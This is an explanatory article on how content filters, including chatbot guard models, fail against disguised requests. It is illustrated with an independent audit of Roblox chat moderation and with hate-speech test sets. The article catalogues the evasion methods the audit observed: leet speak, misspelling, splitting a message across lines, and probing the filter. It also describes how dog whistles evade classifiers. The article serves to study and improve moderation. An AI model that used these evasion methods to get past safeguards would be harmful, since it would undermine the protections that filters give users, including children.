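# Can content filters that read literal text catch disguised harmful requests?

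## What a content filter reads and what it must decide

A content filter automatically allows, blocks or flags messages. Social networks run filters on posts, game companies on chat between players, and chatbot companies on users' questions and the models' answers. All of these filters start from the surface text, which is the characters and words of a message, apart from what a reader takes them to mean. People can express the same harmful meaning in many different surface texts by respelling, rephrasing, translating or merely hinting at it. A disguised request is one worded so that its harmful purpose is hard to see in the surface text.

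How well a filter catches disguised requests depends on how much meaning it extracts from the words. A list of banned words extracts none, while a language model given the rules and the preceding conversation along with the message extracts much, but not all, of the meaning. Filters are therefore literal to different degrees, and those that stay close to the wording catch some disguises, miss others, and block some harmless messages.

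### From text to verdict

A word list, the oldest type of content filter, blocks messages containing listed words or patterns. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, still sells one to companies that build chatbots. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can enter up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter blocks exact matches in the user's prompt and the model's response. AWS also supplies a list of profanities, which it keeps updating. Participants in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), a study of filters that users set for themselves, found word lists easy to understand because they check only for listed terms, but the study also calls them crude because a keyword triggers the filter regardless of who is speaking.

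A classifier is a model trained on examples, rather than programmed with hand-written rules, to score how harmful a message is. The operator compares that score with a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people usually sort thousands of examples into safe and unsafe under a written policy, and the model is then trained to match their labels. The model is not given the policy and learns only from similarities and differences among the examples. In *MTTM*, a study of how to test moderation software, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe older statistical classifiers that rely on word frequencies and often pick up superficial patterns. Neural networks make more use of the surrounding words.

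Even so, a neural classifier can rely on single words. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased towards certain demographic terms because of bias in their training data. To reduce this bias, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", and labelled them hateful when the subject was an ethnic group and safe when it was an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Because the sentences differed in little but their subject, this large gain suggests that the earlier version had learned to recognize words common in hateful content better than hateful content itself.

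A guard model is a language model trained to classify the requests or answers of another language model. An early example was Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), which let operators adjust its list of harm categories. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the mechanism in more detail. The guard model receives a task description, the safety policy, the harm categories, the dialogue and the required output format. It then labels the content safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on context or on the application's rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a policy the developer supplies, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

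Guard models still rely partly on surface wording. The Qwen team trained its model on pairs of similarly worded requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that it would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy at greater length and needs more time and computing power.

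Operators therefore mix the methods. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists exact-match word filters alongside filters for categories of harm and for topics a customer wants to avoid. Wang and colleagues note that Baidu combines a neural network with a huge list of banned words. In fields such as biology, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the messages they select to a reasoning model. This saves money, but a disguised request that the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model, even if that model could have caught it.

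A filter's position matters as well as its kind. An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the model's answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service with both. Classifiers grade the prompt and the answer at four levels of severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the prompt fails, the user gets an error message. If the answer fails, the service withholds it or, if the answer is being streamed, stops the stream when it detects the harmful content. When the filtering system is down, the request goes through unfiltered. An output filter has an advantage against disguised requests because a useful answer must usually say plainly what the request only hinted at. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, warns that a filter can mistakenly flag a model's refusal simply because it discusses the harmful subject.

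### Three ways in which wording and meaning part

Suppose an office is planning a surprise party for a colleague called Anna and, to keep it secret, sets the chat system to block every message containing the word "party".

A careless colleague can get past the list by changing characters, as in "p4rty". People can easily read the word, but it isn't on the list. The administrator can add it, and then add each new spelling that appears. One participant in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of how disabled people deal with abuse on social media, described constantly updating her filters with new variations of a single insulting phrase.

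Or the colleague can substitute words. "The celebration is on Friday" is a paraphrase, and "la fiesta es el viernes" is the same message in Spanish. Staff might also agree to call the party "the budget meeting". That phrase would then work much like a coded word, which looks ordinary but carries a second meaning for some readers. In the cases that concern moderators, the second meaning is hostile or illicit. A longer word list can catch "celebration", with some drawbacks, but it can hardly catch "budget meeting", because the office also holds real budget meetings. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, discuss a real case in which users of some internet forums had turned the product name "Skype" into a slur. They judged a word list impractical there, and doubted that methods that learn a word's associations from large amounts of text would suffice, because the innocent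 sense is much more common.

The last possibility is implication, where a reader understands from words and context together something that no word states. "Keep Anna out of the kitchen until four, and has anyone bought candles?" implies the party using only harmless words, with no odd spelling or code. Waseem and colleagues call abuse of this type implicit. They compare the difference between explicit and implicit abuse to the one in linguistics between denotation, a term's literal meaning, and connotation, its social and cultural associations. One of their examples is a comment praising somebody's breathtaking intelligence, which reads as a compliment unless the reader knows it was a sarcastic reply to a beauty contestant's poor answer. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example of a remark that someone of your background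 must find a task challenging, which implies inferiority without mentioning it. Implied meaning also matters in the law of slander and libel, where an innuendo is the part of a claim that states what people understood the quoted words to mean.

A filter can undo a respelling with a table of look-alike characters and a paraphrase with knowledge of the language, but to catch an implied meaning it needs facts that may not be in the message. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a paper on explaining implied hostility to women, says that a system has to infer such meanings from background knowledge, and that this remains hard. The paper also cites a finding that mentions of particular people, places or groups can improve the detection of explicit hate speech but worsen the detection of implicit hate speech.

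### Same meaning, same verdict

An ideal filter would be indifferent to all this. Write *M*(*m*, *c*) for what a competent reader takes message *m* to mean in context *c*, and *V*(*m*, *c*) for the filter's verdict on it. The ideal is then, for any two messages in the same context:

$$M(m_1, c) = M(m_2, c) \;\Rightarrow\; V(m_1, c) = V(m_2, c)$$

If two messages mean the same thing in the same context, the filter should give them the same verdict. To test moderation software against this rule, Wang and colleagues altered the characters, words or sentences of toxic messages while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the software still labelled them toxic. Nobody has to label the new messages, because the old labels should carry over. A label flip is a change of verdict when a message is reworded without changing its meaning, and later researchers have counted such flips in guard models.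 The test is valid only if the rewording keeps the meaning. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of the test cases produced by leading automatic methods had altered meaning or broken grammar, and a flip on such a case is not evidence that the filter failed.

A literal filter breaks the rule by allowing some messages it should block and blocking others it should allow. The office's list blocks "the party starts at four" but allows "the celebration starts at four", which reveals the secret. It also blocks "the other party has signed the contract" but allows "the other company has signed the contract", though both are innocent. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter prevented residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) classifies messages in a table by whether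 they contain a keyword and whether they are abusive or offensive. A keyword list misses abusive messages that contain no keyword and blocks harmless messages that do. Adding words to the list catches more abusive messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

The *c* in the formula also matters. "Keep Anna out of the kitchen until four" may be about a wet floor, or it may have a harmful purpose. A filter that receives only this line must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however well it understands English.

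A filter that allows everything or blocks everything satisfies the consistency formula perfectly, so we also have to count its errors.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful message that the filter lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless message that it blocks or flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.

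With a classifier, the balance between misses and false alarms depends on the threshold, the score at which the operator chooses to flag a message. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, where scores run from 0 to 1, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the system flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. Microsoft lets customers set the severity above which its service blocks a prompt or an answer.

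No single setting is right for every purpose. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, for two modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" messages as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On Aegis, a public test set, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another public test set, the same model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The scores changed with how well each mode's line between safe and unsafe matched the test set's labels, so a headline accuracy figure partly measures whether the filter and the test set follow the same policy.

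The share of flags that are correct has a name of its own, precision, and it depends heavily on something outside the filter: the base rate, or how common harmful messages are in the traffic. Take 1,000,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, and a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful messages. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999. Of its 10,094 flags, then, 95 are right, or 0.94%. There are about 105 false alarms for every true one, from a filter that many people would describe as 95% accurate. In general, as *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, writes it,

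$$\text{precision} = \frac{R \cdot r}{R \cdot r + F \cdot (1 - r)}$$

where *R* is the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *r* the base rate. Keeping the detection rate at 95% and varying the other two gives the following:

| Harmful messages per million | False-alarm rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
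| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold raises precision about as much as increasing the number of harmful requests a hundredfold. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% in the first row would add five correct flags and leave precision below 1%.

Measured systems show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to spot when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. One detector ranked attacked runs above harmless ones quite well. But when attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, was 11.7% when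 all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard ones that it easily confused with attacks.

This last result is a problem for filters that rely on wording, because their hard cases are harmless messages that share words with harmful ones, such as the contract with the other party or the nurse asking about an overdose. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends pairing every attack in a test with a harmless message that has similar surface features, but warns that these difficult counterparts can make a defence look worse than it would on typical traffic. A tester needs the difficult cases to find out whether a filter distinguishes meanings or only words, and a sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how many people it will wrongly block.

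## Roblox's chat filter and the limits of checking one message at a time

Roblox is an online platform where people, many of them children, play games made by other users. A content filter checks each chat message before it appears and replaces whatever it blocks with hash marks. Roblox (2025) reported 6.1 billion chat messages a day. The company started with a rule-based filter more than a decade ago and around 2020 introduced one built on transformers, the kind of neural network that underlies today's language models.

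*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) is the first independent audit of this filter. Roblox does not give outsiders a data feed of its chat, so the team, from the University of Arizona and Arizona State University, joined public game servers and recorded the chat window for 336 hours in 2024 and 2025. They covered four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP), in the versions for ages 9 and up and 13 and up. Software then read the text from the video, which yielded 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users.

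The team checked the software against two hours of video that they had transcribed by hand. It recovered about 92% of the messages, and its text matched theirs to 97.4% on average, which means roughly one wrong character in forty. That is good for filmed text, but the software may have produced some of the odd spellings being studied.

To find harmful messages that got past the filter, the researchers cut the chat into blocks of 50 lines and labelled 2,000 of them by hand. They used the labelled blocks to choose a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which classified the rest. They then read samples of the blocks it had marked as unsafe until they stopped finding new patterns. They also picked 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages, and read 12,612 messages to see how these users responded to the masking.

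### What the filter masked and what it let through

The filter masked all or part of 88,273 messages, 4.3% of the total. It usually caught common swear words standing alone. Sometimes it masked a whole phrase, which Kaushik and Hasan take as a sign that it uses more than a word list. It also masked the name of an outside chat app and some place names.

The filter did much worse with harm that built up over several turns. In one exchange, a player said they wanted to see another, who gave a number and described two cars, apparently to identify a house. They discussed the address, and the first player proposed meeting that day. The filter masked only one line, which came after the question about the address. Few of these lines would justify a block on their own, since friends often say they want to see each other. Together, though, they look like grooming, in which someone builds a child's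 trust to abuse them. Grooming was the largest category of harm in the conversations the researchers reviewed.

Some of the messages that got through were recognizable as harmful without any context, such as players saying they wished to die or threatening to tear out somebody's lungs. The audit also lists "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm, but the player may have been describing the game, since characters can die in it. When the researchers checked 440 of the conversations the language model had flagged, they judged 118 harmless, including 41 of the 80 it had flagged for sexual content.

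### How users got round the filter

Kaushik and Hasan sort the workarounds into six kinds. Some users changed characters by misspelling a masked word, often phonetically, or by using leet speak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. Others changed the words by rephrasing the sentence, writing the same information in another form, or using an abbreviation. Kaushik and Hasan call these abbreviations code words, but every one they saw stood for an insult or a swear word, and none was an ordinary phrase with a hidden meaning, like the office's "budget meeting".

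Splitting a message across several lines was the most common workaround in the sample. In the last kind, probing, the user finds other workarounds by trying one variant after another and seeing which ones appear. The hash marks make this easier because they show the sender which part of the message the filter blocked.

The researchers chose these 94 people because the filter had repeatedly masked their messages, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often ordinary players try to evade it.

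### How a filter undoes a respelling

Against changed characters, a filter can use normalisation, which converts a message to a standard spelling before comparing it with a list. Take the office that blocks the word "party", and a colleague who types "P-4-R-T-Y":

1. The filter converts capitals to small letters and strips any accents, which gives "p-4-r-t-y".
2. It looks up each digit and symbol in a table of look-alikes and substitutes the letter, which gives "p-a-r-t-y".
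3. It removes punctuation and spaces, which leaves "party".
4. It compares the result with the list and finds a match.

One entry in the table covers every listed word that contains the letter, so the administrator no longer has to add each variant by hand. But a digit may resemble two different letters, stand for a sound instead of a shape, or just be a number. A careful filter therefore checks several possible readings as well as the original text.

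Misspellings need approximate matching, which accepts words that are close to a listed one. Kaushik and Hasan use such a measure to compare the software's transcriptions with their own:

$$\text{Sim}(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

where *M* is the number of matching characters and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two strings. "Partty" and "party" share five characters and have eleven between them, so their similarity is 10/11, or 0.91. A filter that blocks everything above 0.9 will catch the misspelling. It will also block "partly", which scores exactly the same.

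Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox combine rules of this kind with regularly updated lists of slang. They expect rules to catch respellings faster and more cheaply than a language model, and perhaps more reliably, so the model could be used to detect grooming instead. They did not test the combination.

Normalisation doesn't help with coded words like "the budget meeting", which are already spelled correctly. It also fails when a user splits a word across messages. If a colleague sends "par" and then "ty", the filter checks each line separately and finds "party" in neither. It could join each user's recent lines before matching, but by the time the last piece arrives, the others are already on everyone's screen. Joining also works only when the user has split a listed word. If someone spreads the meaning over several lines, with a remark about the kitchen followed by a question about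 candles, the joined text still contains no listed word.

### The Scunthorpe problem

A common type of false alarm is called the Scunthorpe problem, after the town whose residents were locked out by AOL's filter. It happens when a filter uses substring matching, which looks for a listed string anywhere in the text, including inside a longer word. With "party" on its list, the office's filter would block "the counterparty has signed".

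The usual remedy is to match whole words only. This lets "counterparty" through, but also "partytime" and any other listed word that a user runs together with its neighbour. Removing spaces catches these but brings back false matches, and more of them, because the filter now finds words that nobody wrote. "Has the part you ordered arrived?" becomes "hasthepartyouorderedarrived", which contains "party". Joining a user's lines has the same effect when one line ends in "part" and the next begins with "you".

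The audit doesn't show how often this happens on Roblox, because the hash marks hid the original words from the researchers too. Roblox says it trains its systems to err on the side of removing anything that might break a rule, and adds messages to its training data when a user appeals successfully. It also reports that a newer filter for personal information cut false alarms by 30%, and that this led to a 25% increase in the personal information it detected. This is probably because having fewer false alarms let Roblox lower the threshold at which the filter flags a message.

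### How far the audit's evidence goes

The audit gives no detection rate, which would require a count of all harmful messages, both caught and missed. The filter masked 88,273 messages, some of them probably harmless. Of the 1,967 English blocks the researchers labelled by hand, 287 (about 15%) still contained something unsafe. If that share holds for all 38,856 blocks, about 5,700 of them contain at least one missed message. These figures are consistent with very different detection rates. If each of those 5,700 blocks contains exactly one miss and every masked message was harmful, the filter caught 94% of harmful messages. If each contains ten misses and half the masked messages were harmless, it caught 44%.

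Roblox may still have acted on a harmful message that appeared on screen. According to APH Networks' *Roblox Rolls Out System to Spot Child-Endangerment Chat Messages*, Roblox has since late 2024 run a second system, Sentinel, which flags chat for investigation. A video of the chat window cannot show these flags or any suspension that followed. In the audit, a message that "escaped" is therefore one that other players could read, whether or not Roblox later acted on it.

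Whether the filter is blind to context depends on whether context means the other words in a message or the messages that came before it. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* calls the system context-aware, and the masked phrases support this. Roblox says its personal-information filter treats every chat message as a separate request, which fits the narrower meaning of context within a single message. Kaushik and Hasan conclude that Roblox decides largely message by message and takes little account of a user's record. They infer this from what appeared on screen, without access to the system. A filter that read earlier messages but blocked only when it was very confident would produce some of the same results, though that would not fit well with the company's stated preference for removing too much.

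Finally, the recordings come from public servers of four social games and are mostly in English. They don't show whether chat is better or worse on private servers, which individual users control.

### What Roblox changed in 2026

Kaushik and Hasan wrote that they were still passing their findings to Roblox, and Help Net Security's article on the audit includes no reply from the company. But Roblox had announced changes in March 2026, after the researchers had finished recording and two months before the audit appeared.

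Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a filter in three parts. Rules let the company block new material within minutes of a real-world event. Small specialised models check messages for particular violations, but Roblox says they are poor at reasoning and at handling evolving terms. The third part, which is new, is a set of very large models that check the messages the small models can't classify with confidence. Roblox reports better detection of leet speak and a twentyfold reduction in missed attempts to share or request personal information. In its press release, it calls the improvements in detection early results from its own testing.

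The announcement gives neither the old miss rate nor the new one. The National's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026) reports that a Roblox manager told a police conference in Dubai that the company detects up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. If that figure describes the new filter, and the company measured both filters in the same way, the old one missed at least 40%. Neither claim comes with a false-alarm rate. The article also puts Roblox's traffic at 6.5 million messages a day, about a thousandth of the company's own figure, so its numbers may be unreliable. When parents asked whether AI could recognise grooming that relied on code words and emojis, the manager acknowledged that no AI system is perfect.

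The large models should help catch messages that look odd, such as those full of substituted characters, but they are less likely to help catch the gradual grooming of a child. A question about somebody's school year looks harmless, so a small model that reads only that line will rate it safe with high confidence and not pass it on to a large model. Roblox says that the large models assess more context, but does not say whether this includes earlier messages.

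The second change is automatic rewording. The filter used to replace a message containing a swear word with hash marks, but now it substitutes a polite version. For example, it changes an impatient player's abbreviated curse to "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the system has reworded the message, and the sender still faces penalties for repeated swearing. The feature works only in in-game chat between age-checked users in similar age groups. Roblox eventually wants to stop using hash marks, and concedes that the rewording will not always be right. At launch, the feature covered only profanity, which the old filter already handled best.

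Roblox also reports that on-screen warnings and time-outs reduced the number of filtered messages by 5% in an experiment. Players may have become more polite, or some may have learned to avoid the filter, as the 94 users in the audit did. Penalties arising from abuse reports also fell by 6%, which makes the first explanation more likely.

Kaushik and Hasan want Roblox to judge conversations instead of single messages. They accept that doing this for everyone would take too much computing power, so they propose a slower, more capable model for users who have had more than a certain number of messages masked, with human moderators helping where possible. Their results suggest that accuracy is also a problem. Reading the hand-labelled blocks 50 lines at a time, gpt-oss-120b found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. Such a model could help to choose which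 conversations a moderator should read, but it would disrupt a great deal of harmless play if it masked messages on its own.

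## How classifiers handle hate speech without slurs

Roblox's filter did best with single swear words. Hate speech, which is abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group such as a race or religion, often contains none. A post can suggest that a group is stupid, criminal or unwelcome in words that any blocklist would allow. Tests between 2020 and 2023 found that trained classifiers, which ought to handle such posts better than a list, relied on vocabulary far more than their headline scores suggested.

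### Why slurs and group names become shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever separates the posts that people labelled hateful from the rest, and in much of the training data the easiest difference to learn is vocabulary. Hate speech is rare, so researchers who need thousands of examples often search for them by keyword. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in two widely used collections of tweets, where about 70% and 74% of the hateful posts contained swear words. A classifier trained on either collection can find most of the hateful posts by their swearing, and has few hateful posts without it to learn from.

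Classifiers can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate speech. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of one popular collection in which over 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people were toxic. Suppose 1,000 training posts mention Jews and 930 are toxic. The rule "flag every post that mentions Jews" is right 930 times, so training offers little reward for learning anything subtler. A test on posts from the same collection won't expose the rule. But on an ordinary website, where perhaps 20 in 1,000 such posts are hostile, the rule is wrong 980 times.

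These shortcuts cause both missed hate speech and false alarms. A post that insinuates something hateful without a slur resembles the harmless posts in the training data, so the classifier misses it. False alarms occur when people use the telltale words innocently. Some are quoting an insult to condemn it, which researchers call counter-speech. Others have reclaimed a slur against their own group as a friendly term, or are mentioning that they are Muslim.

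Classifiers can mistake harmless text for hate speech because of words that don't refer to people. The Swaddle's *AI Can Mistake Chess Lingo for Hate Speech* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that ran two classifiers on more than 680,000 comments from five YouTube chess channels. The researchers read a sample of the flagged comments and found that 82% were not hate speech. Words such as "black", "white" and "attack" seemed to be responsible. The rarity of real hate speech in the comments probably contributed too.

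### Four test sets and what each isolates

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own test sentences instead of collecting posts. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, they chose 29 kinds of sentence, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". They used templates to insert seven groups in turn, so every group gets the same sentences. The finished set has 3,728 sentences.

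The team tested two commercial services and two versions of BERT, an earlier language model that researchers often adapt as a classifier. They had trained each version on a different one of the two collections full of swearing. One of the services, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity and related qualities. The table gives the percentage of sentences each classifier judged correctly.

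| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct verdict | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied insult | "[group] belong in a zoo" | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]" | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive mention | "I love [group]" | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
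| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Reclaimed slur | a slur used between friends | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

Perspective caught 89.5% of all the hateful sentences but passed only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, only 7.8 points higher than a filter that flagged everything would score, since 68.8% of the sentences are hateful. Both versions of BERT scored below 68.8%. SiftNinja, the other commercial service, caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

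The two versions of BERT share a design but were trained on different data. One passed 21% of the neutral mentions and the other 59%, so training data matters a great deal. The row for implied insults is the least informative, because a classifier doesn't need to understand insinuation to catch a sentence that puts a named group in a zoo.

To study real insinuation, ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets that American hate groups' accounts had posted, reposted or sent as replies between 2015 and 2017. They narrowed these down by topic, then used a classifier and lists of slurs to remove tweets that were probably openly hateful. Paid workers labelled a sample of the rest, marking 933 tweets as explicitly hateful, 4,909 as implicitly hateful and 13,291 as not hateful. The resulting dataset, the Implicit Hate Corpus, isolates hate speech that lacks the usual vocabulary, and only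 3.2% of its hateful posts contain swear words.

Perspective scored an F1 of 55.2 out of 100 on the corpus. Its accuracy was 63.7%, about what a filter would get by never flagging anything, because roughly 60% of the corpus is harmless. BERT did better after training on the corpus, with an F1 of up to 70.4.

This best version missed 36% of the tweets that glorified hate groups or otherwise incited violence, and 30% of those that presented white people as the real victims of racism. It missed only 9% of the ironic tweets and 6% of the threats. The result for irony is surprising because irony should be hard to detect. Both low rates are probably due to how the team built the corpus. Irony and threats were rare, so the researchers used another BERT classifier to find more examples, and they warn that examples found this way may be easier to classify.

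The ToxiGen dataset was designed so that classifiers can't judge a statement by the group it names. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, aiming for equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones about each. Classifiers can't rely on swearing either, because 98.2% of the statements contain none. For some statements, the team also steered GPT-3 towards wording that would mislead a classifier.

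The ToxiGen paper measures classifiers by how often they score a toxic statement higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A version of BERT adapted for abusive language scored 0.57 on the human-checked part of the paper's dataset, which GPT-3 wrote, and 0.96 after further training on ToxiGen. On three collections of posts written by people, the same training raised its scores from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. Much of the larger gain therefore seems to come from learning how GPT-3 writes.

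ToxiGen's labels are also rough, because they record what the researchers prompted GPT-3 to write rather than what it wrote. In a check of 62 prompts meant to produce toxic statements, people judged 68% of the results toxic when GPT-3 wrote without steering and 40% when the researchers steered it.

The fourth set is a glossary of dog whistles, coded words that only an in-group is meant to understand. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) lists 340 of them, mostly American. One is "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". When the researchers replaced the group's name in hateful sentences with a dog whistle, Perspective consistently rated the sentences far less toxic. The rest of each sentence was still hateful, so the score had depended heavily on the name.

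### A sentence that turns hostile through shared knowledge

One tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus reads: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". None of these words is hostile. Read literally, the tweet is a complaint that an American company must employ Americans, which makes little sense.

To understand the tweet, a reader has to infer three things. The first is that the writer is being sarcastic and would be glad if Disney had to hire Americans. The second is that the writer is complaining that Disney has been hiring foreigners instead. With only these two, the tweet reads as a complaint about jobs, as it would if a union official had written it, and many moderators would leave it alone. The third is that the tweet comes from the circle of a hate group, where "Americans" means white Americans. ElSherief and colleagues therefore read it as an attack on Disney for hiring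 people who aren't white.

A filter might detect the sarcasm from the wording, and its training data might cover the row about Disney. But the third fact is about the account, so the filter would need to see who posted the tweet and what else they had posted. Few classifiers use such information. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* notes that platforms' rules often take the author's intention into account, while abuse-detection models typically aren't designed to capture it.

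General knowledge didn't help BERT classify these tweets. When ElSherief and colleagues gave it related entries from either of two large databases, one of facts and one of everyday associations between words, its F1 fell slightly, from 70.4 to 69.9 with one database and 69.3 with the other. They also examined 100 hateful tweets that BERT had missed. A quarter depended on how the writer framed a person or group, as when a news headline mentions that three convicted people were Muslims. In 19%, the hostility lay in the connection between two harmless statements, such as "I like him and he's white". Coded symbols accounted for 15%, and irony for another 15%.

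### Coded words that are newer than the filter

A model can decode a dog whistle only if its training data explained the code or the context reveals its meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 480 forms of the expressions in their glossary, using 12 prompts for each. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt neither defined dog whistles nor hinted at a secret, and in 54.3% when the prompt included both a definition and the word "secretly". Every prompt identified the expression to be explained, whereas a content filter has to notice it among ordinary words.

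GPT-3 did better with expressions from formal politics (56% of answers) than with those from informal online talk (29%). This is a problem for a filter because people invent some of the online terms to evade moderation and replace them once moderators catch on. A model can't have learned a code that came into use after its training data ended.

An operator could add new terms to a word list, but the filter would then also block innocent uses of those terms. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which presents a large collection of dog whistles in context, gives the example of "soy", which some circles use as an insult implying weakness and effeminacy but which otherwise refers to a bean. A guard model that reads a written policy is more promising because the operator can add an explanation of the new term. Somebody still has to find the term first, and Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that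 researchers outside the in-group may not know it exists.

A coded term may be losing its use by the time a filter learns to recognize it. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on temporary release. His name became a dog whistle, but critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist. In the records of Congress, mentions of Horton quickly shifted from very conservative speakers towards more liberal ones, and the name no longer worked as a code. A filter that still treated it as a code would mostly have flagged the advertisement's critics.

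*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating implied hate as a single problem. It separates targeted and context-dependent cases from shallow ones, which simple classifiers can handle because the meaning has become public knowledge. An operator could then save its expensive models for the harder cases, though it would need a way to recognise them.

Melillo, Gill and Japkowicz recommend pairing AI tools with human research teams in *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026, republished by Homeland Security Newswire). Their project at American University, Unmasking Antisemitism, combines AI with close reading and survey experiments to study direct and coded terms. They argue that coded speech evades moderators and can also recruit people whom open slurs would put off. If they are right, the posts filters are most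 likely to miss include some of the most effective propaganda.

### Language models since 2025

Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat the tests of it after that. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and will not help users move to a replacement. It explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Researchers will lose a shared measurement tool as well as a filter, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) treats the service as measurement infrastructure.

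Many newer systems use a general language model instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight openly available models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. People had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic. Nearly every tweet was on these subjects, so spotting a group's name could help a model only a little. The models received a widely adopted but disputed definition of antisemitism, with examples in most of the tests.

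Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flagging every tweet would have scored 0.29, so the model did much better than that but was still far from reliable. To get this score, the researchers told the model to reason in five steps, ran it 30 times on each tweet, and took a majority vote. The most useful steps were checking for sarcasm or criticism, asking whether the post promoted antisemitism or raised awareness of it, and judging the writer's overall attitude. Most of the models might have done better without the step that compared the post with the definition.

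These models relied on the old shortcuts too. Patel and colleagues found that they flagged posts just for containing offensive or stereotypical terms, and mistook quotations and news reports for the writer's own views. They also flagged a typing error that happened to spell a slur and a proper name that resembled one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the score doesn't show the best the method can do.

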